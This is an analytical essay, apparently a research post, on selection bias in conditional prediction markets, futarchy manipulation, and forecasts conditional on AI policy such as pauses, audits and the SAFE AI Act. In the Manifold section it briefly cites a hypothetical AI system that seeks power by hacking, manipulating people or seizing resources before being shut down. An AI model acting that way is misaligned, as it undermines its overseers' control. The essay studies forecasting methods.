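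Ford's markets on weekly car sales were easier to judge because every contract had an outcome. Their average squared error was about 25% smaller than that of Ford's own expert, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted an internal market after it forecast trouble for a project. The published record may therefore overrepresent markets that managers liked.

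### Organizations that follow their own token

Optimism used a market to choose five grants in a 2025 contest. Some blockchain organizations go further by automatically adopting or rejecting each proposal based on their own token's conditional prices.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* uses hypothetical figures to describe five ways to exploit this rule. In each example, a proposal passes if the token's price in the "pass" market, where trades stand only if the proposal passes, is at least 2% above its price in the "fail" market. The "fail" price is $1 before any interference.

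In the most direct attack, someone proposes that the organization pay him $1 million for consulting work it doesn't need. Paying him would reduce the token's value to 98 cents. He keeps the "pass" price at $1.02 by buying every token offered in that market, at a loss of 4 cents each if the proposal passes. If other traders sell him 10 million tokens and it passes, he loses $400,000 on them and receives $1 million. If they sell enough to make the proposal fail, his purchases are canceled and he loses almost nothing. Holders may not sell enough to stop him, because they would give up their tokens if the proposal passed, and many would rather keep tokens that have lost a little value.

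Other attacks rely on withholding work or information. A proposer can promise useful work but do it only if defending the price turns out to cost more than the work. He can also keep the details of a bad proposal secret. In one example, a sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that a vague proposal is bad, but still expects to lose $8,400 by betting against it, because she would lose much more if the hidden details were good than she would win if they were bad.

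Another attack exploits selection bias. A proposer asks for $600,000 for an advertising campaign. The campaign has a 20% chance of including a partnership that would make it worth $1.2 million. Otherwise, it is worth $100,000. The campaign loses $280,000 on average, but if traders expect it to pass only with the partnership, they will price the token at $1.02 in the "pass" market.

With these numbers, though, the price reaches $1.02 only if the campaign never passes without the partnership, and in that case passing it does no harm. The organization loses money if the market can close before traders learn of the partnership, as in Dynomight's variant of the coin experiment.

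The last attack works even when prices correctly measure cause and effect. A company that supplies trading services to the organization asks for a $500,000 grant in return for $100,000 of value, and threatens to withdraw its services if the proposal fails. The threat lowers the "fail" price to 96.5 cents, while the overpriced grant lowers the "pass" price only to 99 cents. Given the threat, paying is the better option, but an organization that always pays invites more threats.

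A holder of the token of Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, replied that markets would discount such proposals more heavily than these examples assume. He described a real case in which someone asked Kleros to hire him as a developer at an inflated salary. The direct cost might have been 1% or 2% of the token's value, but the holder would have priced the token 5% to 10% lower if the proposal passed, because it would have meant that Kleros had started hiring people for political reasons.

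If passing the proposal would encourage more people to make such requests, that larger discount correctly includes the harm as a causal effect. But the discount is partly selection bias if passing the proposal would only reveal that Kleros was already badly run. The token's price after the vote wouldn't show which explanation is right, because it would fall in either case.

### The option that nobody took

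The cases differ in who made the decision and what private information they had.

| Case | Who decided | What they knew that traders might not | What nobody observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations of 1996 and 2004 | Primary voters, and politicians deciding whether to run | Their own intentions | How another nominee would have done |
| Presidential election of 2004 | Voters | How they would vote | Share prices under President Kerry |
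| Invasion of Iraq | The US government | Secret intelligence and military plans | Oil and share prices without a war |
| Ford's features | Managers | Costs, and which features they meant to test | Customers' interest in untested features |
| Token-based organizations | An automatic rule | Nothing, though proposers may have secrets | The token's price after the opposite decision |

Only the contracts on the chosen option can be checked against what happened. Traders expected Dole to lose by 5.2 points if he was nominated, and he lost by 9.2. Their forecasts for his rivals for the Republican nomination couldn't be checked because those candidates weren't nominated.

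A longer record of similar decisions wouldn't solve this problem, even if the prices proved perfectly accurate. In the earlier example with 20,000 worlds, someone could check both contracts against every outcome, find no error in either, and still wrongly conclude that pauses cause catastrophes. The record doesn't show what would have happened without a pause in the worlds that had one.

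## Existing markets and forecasts conditional on AI policy

Manifold, Metaculus, Kalshi and Polymarket appear to have no well-traded market conditional on a pause in AI development. The closest questions, including those from forecasting studies, mostly have between 2 and 28 participants, and few are conditional on a policy.

Ordinary markets on whether a pause will happen are also small. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* has nine traders and gives a 23% chance by the end of 2033. It counts only a halt with real enforcement, backed either by all the major powers or by a coalition willing to coerce the rest. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* has three traders and gives a 25% chance that a company pauses by itself before 2027. *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a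 Kalshi contract relisted by the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, stood at 13% in June 2026.

The Kalshi contract bars anyone with "material, non-public information" from trading. If Kalshi opened a market on AI incidents conditional on such a pause, a similar rule would exclude the lab staff whose trades Hanson thinks would reduce selection bias.

*Mantic Monday*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests why the large exchanges neglect such subjects. It observes that important questions, such as whether selling US chips to China will help China win the AI race, tend to be long-term, conditional or hard to resolve. Exchanges can grow faster by offering bets on sport.

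### Forecasts from a policy workshop

The clearest forecasts conditional on an AI policy come from a two-day workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had recently called for a six-month pause. About 20 experts and professional forecasters took part, and an average of five or six answered each question. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median answers.

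One question was whether language models acting as agents would rewrite the software around them to become more capable. The forecasters gave this kind of recursive self-improvement a 90% chance without restrictions on models' access to their own programming interfaces, and a 67% chance with them. They gave the restrictions only a 7% chance by 2027. If the government also banned companies from openly releasing the most powerful models, their estimate for self-improvement fell to 60%, but they gave that combination of policies a 5% chance.

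Aldred treats the 23-point gap as the effect of the restrictions when he concludes that making them more likely could have a high impact. The workshop's other forecasts suggest that an earlier AI catastrophe could be a confounder. Participants gave US limits on computing power a 30% chance by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% otherwise. They repeatedly argued that a "warning shot" would make new policies politically possible. If the same is true of interface restrictions, governments would tend to adopt them when self-improving agents had already caused trouble, and the restrictions would look less useful than they are.

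A threefold difference is large enough to matter. If we used those two probabilities in the earlier pause example, the pause would still appear to raise the risk of catastrophe, from 13.8% to 15.4%.

It is unclear whether the forecasters allowed for this. A trader in a conditional market loses money if she ignores the reasons for a policy, but a workshop participant can just imagine that someone imposes it. Some participants seem to have done so. They thought that more than ten developers were more likely to be at the frontier in 2030 if the US limited computing power (68% against 51%), partly because the limits would keep the leading labs from racing ahead, which is a causal argument. A median of five or six answers may mix causal and conditional probabilities, and a reader can't separate them.

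### Elections and a TikTok ban

In a conditional pair on Metaculus, eleven forecasters gave the US and China a 1% chance of signing an AI treaty if the US banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5% chance if it did neither. Hostility between the two countries is the obvious confounder. It makes a ban more likely and a treaty less likely, so the ban looks more damaging to the prospects of a treaty than it is.

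The condition came true, so Metaculus annulled the 5% forecast. No treaty followed, and the forecasters scored very well on the 1% forecast, but that result is equally consistent with the ban having had no effect on the chance of a treaty.

Elections are better conditions for a market because each side often has a good chance of winning. Even so, Manifold's *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase* (2024) had attracted only 14 traders by July 2025, when its price was 26%. The question was about funding from Congress for the 2026 fiscal year. Trump had already won by then, so the price was an ordinary forecast. While the condition was still open, the main confounder was Congress, which would set the institute's budget. If Trump won, other Republicans were likely to do well too. If they were less willing to fund the institute, the price would make the effect of changing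 the president alone look worse for the institute than it was.

In another Manifold market, traders bet on whether new AI regulation would become law if Kamala Harris won. One commenter, who thought slowing AI down would cause deaths, cited the 90% odds as a reason to lean towards Trump. That comparison also requires the probability of regulation if Trump won. New laws would also depend on the Congress elected alongside Harris, so the price probably overstates the effect of her victory alone. Another commenter had to ask whether bets would be void if she lost.

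### A moratorium as the reason for survival

Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* reverses the usual order by having traders bet on a policy given an outcome. In July 2025, its 27 traders gave "effective international moratorium" a 15% chance of being the main reason. By September, when the market had 28 traders, the moratorium was at 17%, behind "AI winter" (progress stalls) at 33% and "benign superintelligence" at 27%.

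The price can't show how much a moratorium would help, because it depends heavily on how likely a moratorium is. Suppose that a moratorium has a 10% chance of happening and would guarantee survival, and that humanity otherwise has a 55% chance of surviving. A moratorium would then be in force in 17% of the worlds where humanity survives. The figure would also be 17% if a moratorium had a 17% chance of happening and made no difference to survival. In both cases, the judges in those worlds would see a moratorium in force and people still alive, and might well credit the moratorium.

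### Warning signs in place of policies

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the most systematic attempt to find good conditions for forecasts about AI. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of accuracy. They asked each person what events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

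The interviews produced 75 questions. McCaslin and colleagues had eight superforecasters rate the most promising ones by the share of their uncertainty about extinction that the answer could be expected to remove. The highest-rated question, at 6.3%, was whether AI systems will unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world's response will barely reduce the risk of a repeat. The next, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems will shut large numbers of people out of voting, banking, housing or other basic activities.

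Nearly all of the rated conditions are warning signs, not policies. A few partly concern government choices, such as using AI in the control of nuclear weapons. The only condition that is clearly a restriction on AI development comes from a Metaculus question on whether any US federal, state or local government would limit the computing power available to a company or project before 2050. It scored 0.13%.

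The score could be low even if the superforecasters thought such limits would help. They might have considered limits unlikely, or news of a limit might have had two opposing effects on their estimate of the risk, raising it by suggesting that AI is more dangerous than expected and lowering it by suggesting that the government is now containing the danger. In the earlier pause example, the two effects can cancel exactly, so news of a pause has no value as a warning sign even though pausing lowers the risk.

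McCaslin and colleagues looked for conditions that were informative about the outcome, whether or not they caused it. When the superforecasters supposed that no aligned artificial general intelligence existed by 2070, they lowered their estimates of extinction risk by about a fifth on average, probably because a world without an aligned system may have no artificial general intelligence at all. The result therefore doesn't imply that sabotaging alignment research would make people safer.

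Another question began as an expert's scenario in which a major AI disaster pushed the US, China and other countries into close cooperation. The final question is only whether an intergovernmental body that promotes AI standards, with the US and China as members, exists by 2050. It doesn't mention the disaster, but a forecaster who thinks such a body would probably form after a disaster still has to take that into account.

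### The Manifold versions

The institute also put some of the questions on the forecasting sites. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes four conditional pairs and runs until 2100. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events...* covers the chance of extinction by 2100 given each of eight events. It had two traders in May 2026.

One of the eight comes closest to a market on a lab's decision. Extinction traded at 45% if a developer shuts down an AI system by 2050 for seeking power, and at 13% if none does. The condition requires that the system has already hacked, manipulated people, seized resources or done something similar. If no developer shuts one down, that may be because no system behaves that way. The 32-point gap may therefore reflect the risk from having such systems at all, rather than the effect of shutting one down.

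Another pair concerns the response to an AI catastrophe. The price of extinction was 66% if the response is insufficient and 4% otherwise. This gap exaggerates the benefit of trying harder, because the study defines an insufficient response by its results, as one that experts think has cut the chance of a repeat by less than 10%. If AI is very hard to control, even a vigorous response would count as insufficient.

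The prices are also inconsistent with one another. Manifold's separate question *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* put the chance of a shutdown at 66% in May 2025, with eight traders. Combined with the 45% and 13% prices, this implies an overall extinction risk of 34%. But another pair of prices puts the risk at 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall risk can't exceed 13%. McCaslin and colleagues report that even their skilled forecasters often struggled at first to give logically coherent conditional forecasts.

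The table collects the main questions. The last column is a judgement about the likely direction of selection bias, which nobody has measured.

| Outcome, and its condition | Forecast | Participants and date | Likely confounder | How the bias makes things look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents improve themselves, with or without interface restrictions (Aldred) | 67% with, 90% without | 5 or 6, May 2023 | An earlier AI incident | Restrictions look less useful |
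| US–China AI treaty, with or without a TikTok ban or sale (Metaculus) | 1% with, 5% without | 11, undated | Hostile relations | The ban looks more damaging |
| More money for the AI Safety Institute, if Trump wins (Manifold) | 26% | 14, July 2025 | Which party wins Congress | Trump's win looks worse for funding |
| A moratorium is the main reason, if humanity survives to 2035 (Manifold) | 17% | 28, September 2025 | The condition is the outcome, not the policy | No clear direction |
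| Extinction, with or without a shutdown for power-seeking (Manifold) | 45% with, 13% without | 2, May 2026 | AI systems that seek power | Shutdowns look dangerous |
| Extinction after a catastrophe, by quality of response (Manifold) | 66% if insufficient, 4% if not | 2, May 2026 | How hard AI is to control | A better response looks more effective |

### Errors that nobody is paid to correct

With so few traders, these prices may not even be good estimates of the conditional probabilities.

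This problem is worse when the condition is unlikely, because traders gain little by correcting the price. Suppose a policy has a 5% chance of passing by the end of 2030, the same chance the workshop gave to its combination of restrictions. In December 2026, a contract on a major AI incident, conditional on that policy, trades at 40 cents, and a trader is sure it is worth 50. Her expected gain is 5% of 10 cents, or half a cent, and the exchange holds her 40 cents for four years. In a savings account at 4% interest, the same 40 cents would earn almost 7 cents over that time.

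Even if she knew for certain that an incident would follow the policy, she would still expect to gain only 3 cents. Unless the exchange pays interest on stakes, she has no financial reason to correct this price, however wrong it is.

The matching contract, which counts only if the policy doesn't pass, has a 95% chance of counting. Correcting a 10-point error in its price earns an expected 9.5 cents, compared with 0.5 cents for the contract that counts only if the policy passes. So traders have a reason to correct the price without the policy but little reason to correct the price with it, and estimating the policy's effect requires both.

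Some actual conditions are more likely than 5%. In October 2024, the Metaculus forecast for *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* was 20% by 2030 and 37% by 2040. But the higher probabilities are for later dates, so a trader would have to wait longer for her money.

A badly priced market can still influence people. *How I learned to stop trusting prediction markets*, a LessWrong post, criticizes Manifold's newsletter for citing a thinly traded conditional market on Harris's possible running mates in 2024. The newsletter's writer agreed with the criticism and called it "sloppy" to have used the market to justify Gretchen Whitmer as a reasonable choice. He already believed roughly those odds, and the market happened to match them. Somebody with firm views on an AI pause could just as easily find a two-trader market that supports those views.

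### Extinction and its stand-ins

Even with more traders, markets on extinction would have a problem, because a trader who correctly bets on extinction won't be alive to collect. If she cares only about money she can spend, the contract is worthless to her, even if she thinks extinction is likely. The price should therefore fall towards zero both with a pause and without one, and the difference between the two prices would vanish even if a pause greatly reduced the risk.

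The Manifold prices are far above zero, so the traders must have had other motives, such as expressing an opinion. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets*, a list of such questions, calls them "mana-weighted polls", meaning that the opinions of people with more mana, the site's currency, count for more.

Traders can name any price in Manifold's market *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* without expecting to gain or lose anything when it resolves. The bets presumably become void if AI never wipes out humanity, and nobody can collect if it does. Nine traders put Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 48% (more than one organization can be responsible).

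The usual solution is to bet on a proxy, an outcome that leaves people alive to settle their bets. The LessWrong user Scrooge McDuck offers such markets in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* because survival distorts them much less. But a policy can change the proxy without changing the risk it stands for.

Suppose companies have deployed 100 powerful AI systems, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a serious public incident in a given year. The chance of at least one incident is 63%. A law that makes release harder halves the number of deployed systems, and the chance falls to 39%. But companies keep training and using their most capable models internally, where the risk of a catastrophe is the same as before. A market on incidents would correctly predict the 24-point fall. The law really does cause that fall, so this isn't selection bias. The problem is that the market measures public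 incidents rather than the risk of a catastrophe.

A policy can also shift a proxy in the opposite direction. Aldred's "moderate catastrophe" is a disaster that draws a public statement of concern from a senior official, such as a minister or head of state, in one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The forecasters gave this an 80% chance by 2030, against 2% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. A government that had just passed an AI law would probably expect its ministers to comment on AI accidents. More accidents would then count as catastrophes, even if the number of accidents stayed the same.

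### A question about the SAFE AI Act

"The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress, none of which has become law. The closest to a pause is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

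A forecaster might ask, "If the SAFE AI Act becomes law by 31 December 2027, will an AI malfunction in the United States kill at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage between 1 July 2029 and 31 December 2032?" A second question would replace "becomes law" with "does not become law". Starting the count 18 months after the deadline gives the law's measures time to take effect. Using the same dates in both questions also excludes any earlier accident that prompted the law. The damage threshold resembles one in an existing question that McCaslin and colleagues compared with their own.

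The fixed dates don't remove the other reasons for its passage. If the draft became law, a trader would learn or suspect several things:

- Many more members of Congress had come to support strict rules, perhaps because of a serious accident or unexpectedly fast progress. Either would suggest that AI is more dangerous, making the law look worse.
- The largest developers had stopped resisting, perhaps because they already met most of the requirements. Their systems would then be safer anyway, making the law look better.
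- Congress and the president could agree on a complicated law. A government that capable might also handle accidents well, which again favours the law.
- States had probably felt the same public pressure. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so some of the improvement might come from those.
- Supporters might have weakened the bill to get it through. The price would then describe the compromise they expected to pass, not the draft that Transformer describes.

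Passage would also only give the government the power to limit capabilities, which an administration might never use. A question conditional on the government imposing a limit would be closer to a market on a pause, but that condition is even less likely to be met, and the government would probably impose a limit after seeing something alarming.

The evaluators and the liability rules would also affect how many incidents are counted. Evaluators might find that an AI system caused damage outsiders would have blamed on human error, while liability would give companies a reason to dispute that their models were responsible. The high threshold limits this problem because 100 deaths are hard to hide, but it excludes most of the smaller failures that might show sooner whether the law was working.

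## Randomized resolution for AI policy, and what can be done without it

Careful wording can specify the dates in a question about the SAFE AI Act, but it can't remove the reasons Congress might have for passing it. If a coin toss decides whether a policy takes effect, such reasons play no part, so its adoption is not evidence of how dangerous AI is, how capable the government is or what a lab found in its private tests.

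### What a coin does to the price

In the invented pause example, a catastrophe looks more likely given a pause because governments mostly pause when the danger is plain. The danger is plain in 84% of the worlds where they choose to pause, compared with 30% of all worlds. If they decided by flipping a fair coin instead, they would be as likely to pause when the danger was plain as when it wasn't, so the danger would be plain in only 30% of the worlds where they paused.

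The conditional prices therefore equal the causal probabilities, 9.6% with a pause and 15.5% without one. Traders don't need to know what the confounders are, or whether there are any.

Randomized experiments work for the same reason. *Randomizing Law* (Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, 2011) retells the statistician Ronald Fisher's example of a woman who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into her cup first. Fisher observed that nobody could make eight cups exactly alike in every other respect, but an experimenter could serve them in random order.

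A pause ordered by a coin flip isn't identical to a deliberate one. Companies might ignore a pause that had no political support. They also prepare for the policy they expect, so a random pause might surprise them, and the market price would then reflect the expected outcome of a surprise pause. A reader raised an extreme version of this problem in the discussion under *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, a LessWrong post that defends randomization (EDT is evidential decision theory). In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who can't foresee the coin flip fills the closed box according to what the agent does when she isn't using the coin. The prices for both of her options then depend on her usual choice.

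### Which bets stand

Nobody would let a coin flip decide every policy, so the proposals use one only occasionally. Suppose governments announce that there is a 5% chance that a coin flip will decide whether to pause, and that otherwise they will decide as before. The market prices then depend on which bets stand and which are cancelled.

| Design | Catastrophe given a pause | Catastrophe given no pause |
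|---|---|---|
| No coin | 21.4 cents | 10.4 cents |
| A coin decides 5% of the time, and all bets on the adopted option stand | 20.1 cents | 10.5 cents |
| A coin decides 5% of the time, and bets stand only if it did | 9.6 cents | 15.5 cents |

In the second row the coin hardly helps, because nearly all pauses still come from governments' own choices. The coin would have to decide more than 55% of cases for a pause to look safer than no pause. The LessWrong post about the bronze bull makes this objection in general terms. In its model, a coin that decides 5% of cases weakens the association between approval and good times by only 5%.

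The design in the third row is randomized resolution. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* describes it using a 20-sided die. If the die lands on 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision maker chooses freely, and she may follow the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and she decides by tossing a coin. Hanson suggested much the same in 2006, with a coin toss only if two dice both land on one, a 1 in 36 chance.

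A coin flip will sometimes select the worse policy. A government that trusted the prices in the third row would always pause and face a 9.6% risk. If it let a coin flip decide 5% of the time, the risk would rise to about 9.75%.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes that futarchy reject at random 5% of the changes the market would otherwise have approved. He reasons that occasionally skipping a planned change does much less harm than occasionally making an unplanned one. A commenter asked whether the bets would also have to depend on the random rejection. In the pause example they would. If all bets stand, the prices are 21.4 cents with a pause and 10.7 cents without, so the bias remains. If bets on "no pause" stand only after a random rejection, the no-pause price rises to 34.3 cents.

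The gap is then 12.9 points in favour of pausing, which is the true effect in the worlds where governments want to pause. It would help a government decide whether to go through with a pause it already favours, but not a minister who is planning ahead. Skipping a change can also be harmful, since calling off a pause during a scare would raise the risk by those 12.9 points.

### Whether a rich company can buy the decision

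The post about the bronze bull accepts that randomized resolution should produce causal prices, but argues that nobody can act on them. If officials use the prices in any predictable way, the post says, traders will allow for this and the prices will become ordinary conditional ones again. That doesn't follow, because all bets are void whenever officials act on the prices, so a trader's profit depends only on the cases that the coin decides.

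The post's objection about manipulation is more serious. In its example, officials have to award a contract either to Honest Little Guy, the better firm, or to Pork, Inc., which is richer. A coin decides 1% of the time. Otherwise all bets are void, and the officials choose the firm with the higher price about 80% of the time. If Pork keeps its own price higher, the officials give it the contract in 79.2% of all cases. It risks its stake only in the 0.5% of cases where the coin picks Pork. If the contract is worth B and Pork stakes L, its expected gain is at least

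0.99 × 0.8 × B − 0.005 × L.

This is positive for any stake below 158 times B, so Pork could profitably risk about 160 times the contract's value.

The calculation overstates how much Pork can risk in two ways. First, officials who choose the higher-priced firm 80% of the time presumably choose the other one 20% of the time, so manipulation raises Pork's chances by 60 points rather than 80. The limit is then about 119 times B. Second, a contractor doesn't keep the whole value of a contract. If a tenth of it is profit, Pork can risk about 12 times the contract's value. But the formula also understates the limit, because it assumes that Pork loses its entire stake whenever its bets stand. If Pork pays 70 cents for bets that are worth 60 cents, it loses only a seventh of its stake on average.

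However one adjusts the figure, manipulation costs very little when bets are nearly always void, and honest traders earn very little by opposing it. Pork might not need to move the price far, either. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their manipulations on Manifold lasted partly because a 5-point change left the price looking plausible. If two firms are almost equally good, 5 points could change the winner.

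### Larger payouts for rare draws

A sponsor can offer larger payouts when draws are rarer, as in the decision markets of Chen and colleagues, where payments vary inversely with the chance of adoption. If bets stand 1% of the time, she offers 100 times what she would if they always stood.

Pork might normally have to put $1 million at risk to hold its price up. With a 1% draw and no change in payouts, it would lose that money at most 0.5% of the time, for an average loss of up to $5,000. If payouts were 100 times as large, other traders would have 100 times as much to win by betting against Pork, so it would have to risk $100 million, and its average loss would rise to as much as $500,000. That would deter Pork from manipulating the market for a contract that would earn it $500,000, but not for one that would earn it $10 million. Larger payouts remove the advantage that rare draws give manipulators,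 but a company with billions at stake could still afford to manipulate the market, as it could an ordinary decision market.

Somebody has to fund the larger payouts. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* considers a sponsor who wants to spend $10,000 on attracting traders when bets stand only 0.1% of the time. She has to offer $10 million, which she gets back if the bets are void. An insurer who took over this obligation would pay $10,000 on average, and the post estimates a premium of about $10,010. A real insurer would surely want a bigger margin, but the sponsor could probably afford twice that premium.

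Traders have a similar problem, which larger payouts don't solve. A trader who pays 40 cents for a bet worth 50 cents expects to earn only 0.125% on her money if the bet has a 0.5% chance of standing. A savings account at 4% interest would earn as much in 12 days. Multiplying the payouts by 100 also multiplies her stake by 100, so her rate of return stays the same. The exchange can help by tossing the coin soon after the market closes and returning the money from void bets at once, instead of holding it until the outcome is known.

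### Using the same money in a thousand markets

The exchange could also let traders reuse their stakes. One suggestion in the discussion under the post is to run 1,000 markets and announce that a single draw will select the one whose bets stand. A trader with $100,000 can then bet all of it in every market, because she can lose it only once. On average she has $100 at risk in each, the same as if she had divided her money among 1,000 ordinary markets. (It has to be a single draw. If each market had its own 0.1% chance, there would be a 26% chance that two or more would stand, and she might owe money she didn't have.)

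This helps honest traders more than manipulators. Pork cares about only one market and could already have put all its money there, while everyone else can now bet against Pork without giving up their other bets.

The contracts that Wang and Pfeiffer designed solve the traders' problem differently. If the coin has a 0.5% chance of choosing an option, each contract on that option would pay $200 or nothing, and no bets would be void. The trader who pays 40 cents for a contract worth 50 now expects a 25% return. Pork would lose its stake almost every time instead of getting it back. But the sponsor, or whoever insures her, could face a loss that nobody can calculate in advance.

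Rare draws with ordinary payouts would invite manipulation, as the post about the bronze bull argues. But sharing stakes among 1,000 markets can help, contrary to the post's claim that no payout structure can. This requires 1,000 decisions that somebody is willing to leave to chance, and AI policy may have far fewer.

### What governments and labs could leave to chance

A global AI pause isn't suited to randomization. Dynomight recommends the 20-sided die for other purposes but hopes that NATO never uses it to decide on a no-fly zone, and a pause is the same kind of decision. Randomizing a pause would also require the consent of many governments, any of which could refuse to accept the result.

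The people who want a forecast often don't control the decision, so they can't randomize it. A commenter on LessWrong gives the example of someone who fears a lawsuit from Apple and can't make Apple decide by coin toss. An AI company can't commit Congress to a lottery over a licensing law. Even a government can randomize only what it attempts, such as whether to propose a treaty, and the prices would then estimate the effect of proposing one, not of having one.

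Randomization is more promising for smaller decisions. Abramowicz and colleagues argue that governments should routinely assign people, companies or jurisdictions to different rules at random. They observe that past experiments have mostly tested social services or criminal justice, and have almost never varied the legal duties of ordinary companies. They also think that politicians who disagree about a policy's effects might agree to an experiment as they would to a bet, because each side expects to win.

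**Audits.** Since 2003, Brazil has used public lotteries to choose municipalities for federal audits, and for years each lottery chose about 60. The economists Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan estimated that an audit reduced later corruption by 8%. A regulator could choose which AI companies to audit in the same way. It could still audit risky companies more often, as long as it chose randomly within each risk group. For example, it could audit 60% of the companies it considers risky and 5% of the others. If traders know which group a company is in, a price conditional on its being audited has no selection bias. If the regulator keeps the groups secret, an audit suggests that the company is risky, and to correct for this the market's sponsor would have to divide each payout in that market by the company's chance of being audited.

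Regulators can randomize the order in which a rule takes effect. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended its restrictions on betting against a falling share for about 1,000 of the 3,000 largest US companies. It ranked the shares by trading volume and took every third one, which is nearly as good as choosing at random. Two years later it abolished the restrictions for all shares. A licensing law could apply to a randomly chosen half of AI developers a year before the rest. The lottery would be easier to defend as fair because every company would end up under the same rule.

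A lab that releases a model in stages could randomly choose which customers get it first, or which get it with an extra safeguard. The lab controls this decision, repeats it with each new model, and could commit to following the random choice.

In 2008 Oregon used a lottery of this kind to offer places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, to some of the roughly 90,000 people on a waiting list. Sarah Taubman and colleagues found that insurance increased emergency room visits by about 40%, although many people had expected it to reduce them.

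Forecasters may also be willing to bet when few of their forecasts will count. SciStarter's *Replication Markets* invited volunteers to predict whether 3,000 findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. An independent team was to choose only about 200 of them at random for testing, so each forecast had roughly a 1 in 15 chance of counting.

A market needs far fewer random assignments than a scientific trial does, because its estimate comes from what traders know, not from the results. If a coin decides which of two AI companies has to follow a rule, the conditional prices have no selection bias. A trial with the same two companies would show almost nothing, because luck would outweigh the effect of the rule. More random assignments are useful mainly for checking whether the traders' forecasts are accurate.

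### From some companies to all of them

An effect measured on a few companies may not hold when a rule applies to everyone. Suppose AI developers have 20 incidents a year, and a new rule applies to half of the developers, who account for 10 of them. The rule prevents one incident, but it also drives away some risky customers, who cause three incidents a year, to the other half. The companies under the rule now have 6 incidents and the others have 13, so the rule seems to cut incidents by more than half. If it applied to all the companies, the risky customers could not move to an exempt one, and the rule would prevent one incident in each half, reducing the total only from 20 to 18.

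A lottery among individual labs can also err in the opposite direction, making delays look useless even though a general pause would help. A lab that delays a release alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, with no benefit to safety, but if all labs delay together, none of them gains by rushing.

Such differences can be large. In the 1970s, the RAND Health Insurance Experiment randomly assigned American families to insurance plans that differed in generosity. The economist Amy Finkelstein later estimated that the introduction of Medicare, which insured nearly all elderly Americans at once, increased hospital spending by more than six times what one would predict from evidence on individuals. One possible reason is that hospitals invest in new equipment when a whole market gains insurance, but not when a few families do.

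Traders can allow for some of this if the contract is based on the right outcome, such as incidents across the whole industry, conditional on which companies the lottery selects. But they would still be estimating the effect of a rule that covers only some companies, and anyone interested in a general pause would have to extrapolate from that estimate without a market price for a general pause.

### Betting on the danger as well

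Where a lottery is impossible, an exchange can try to remove the bias by adding the confounder to the conditions. In the pause example it would open four markets on a catastrophe, one for each combination of pause or no pause and plain danger or none, plus an ordinary market on whether the danger becomes plain. The four prices would be 25, 40, 3 and 5 cents, and the fifth would be 30 cents. Weighting by that last price gives

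with a pause: 0.30 × 25 + 0.70 × 3 = 9.6 cents;
without one: 0.30 × 40 + 0.70 × 5 = 15.5 cents.

These are the causal probabilities, obtained without randomization. Dynomight describes the same method for a company that might fire its chief executive during a recession, but dislikes it. The method works only if the conditions include everything that affects both the choice and the outcome, and exclude anything the choice causes.

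"The danger is plain" is also too vague for a contract. An exchange might instead use "a government publishes a report of a serious near-miss". Suppose such a report appears in 80% of the worlds where the danger is plain and 10% of the others, and does not itself affect the decision to pause. Repeating the calculation with this condition gives prices of 17.8 cents with a pause and 12.3 cents without. Even this fairly good indicator of the danger removes only about a third of the bias, so the pause still looks harmful.

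Adding more conditions quickly becomes impractical. Five yes-or-no confounders would require 64 markets on a catastrophe, many for combinations that almost never occur. Even with a single confounder, a pause without plain danger happens in 3.5% of the worlds, so traders would have little reason to price that market carefully.

### Close votes and the choice of judges

Sometimes chance decides a policy without anybody planning it. Hanson has suggested election markets in which bets stand only if the vote is nearly tied, on the theory that chance then decides the winner. An exchange could use the same rule for a vote on an AI law.

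In the pause example, suppose the vote comes within one vote of a tie in 10% of the worlds where the danger is plain and 2% of the others, and that chance decides these close votes. A contract on catastrophe would then trade at 18.0 cents given a pause and 28.9 cents given no pause. Both prices are correct for worlds with a close vote, and they correctly show that a pause lowers the risk. But the danger is plain in 68% of those worlds, so the gap of 10.9 points is almost twice the average effect across all worlds.

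The outcome of a close vote in a legislature may not be random. Party leaders often know the count in advance and can postpone a bill that would lose by one vote, so the bills that narrowly pass may be those with more skilful sponsors. A close result can also have effects of its own. In Dynomight's example, a candidate disputes narrow defeats, so a narrow win for the opponent leads to riots. Similarly, an AI law that passed by one vote might have less effect than usual because companies would expect its repeal.

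Court cases offer another source of chance, since US federal appeals courts generally assign judges to cases more or less at random. Suppose that in a lawsuit against a licensing law, a panel sympathetic to regulation would uphold the law with 80% probability and a sceptical panel with 30%. If a contract on an incident trades at 11 cents given the sympathetic panel and 13 cents given the sceptical one, the 2-point difference in risk comes from a 50-point difference in the law's chance of survival. Dividing 2 points by 0.5 suggests that upholding the law lowers the risk by 4 points.

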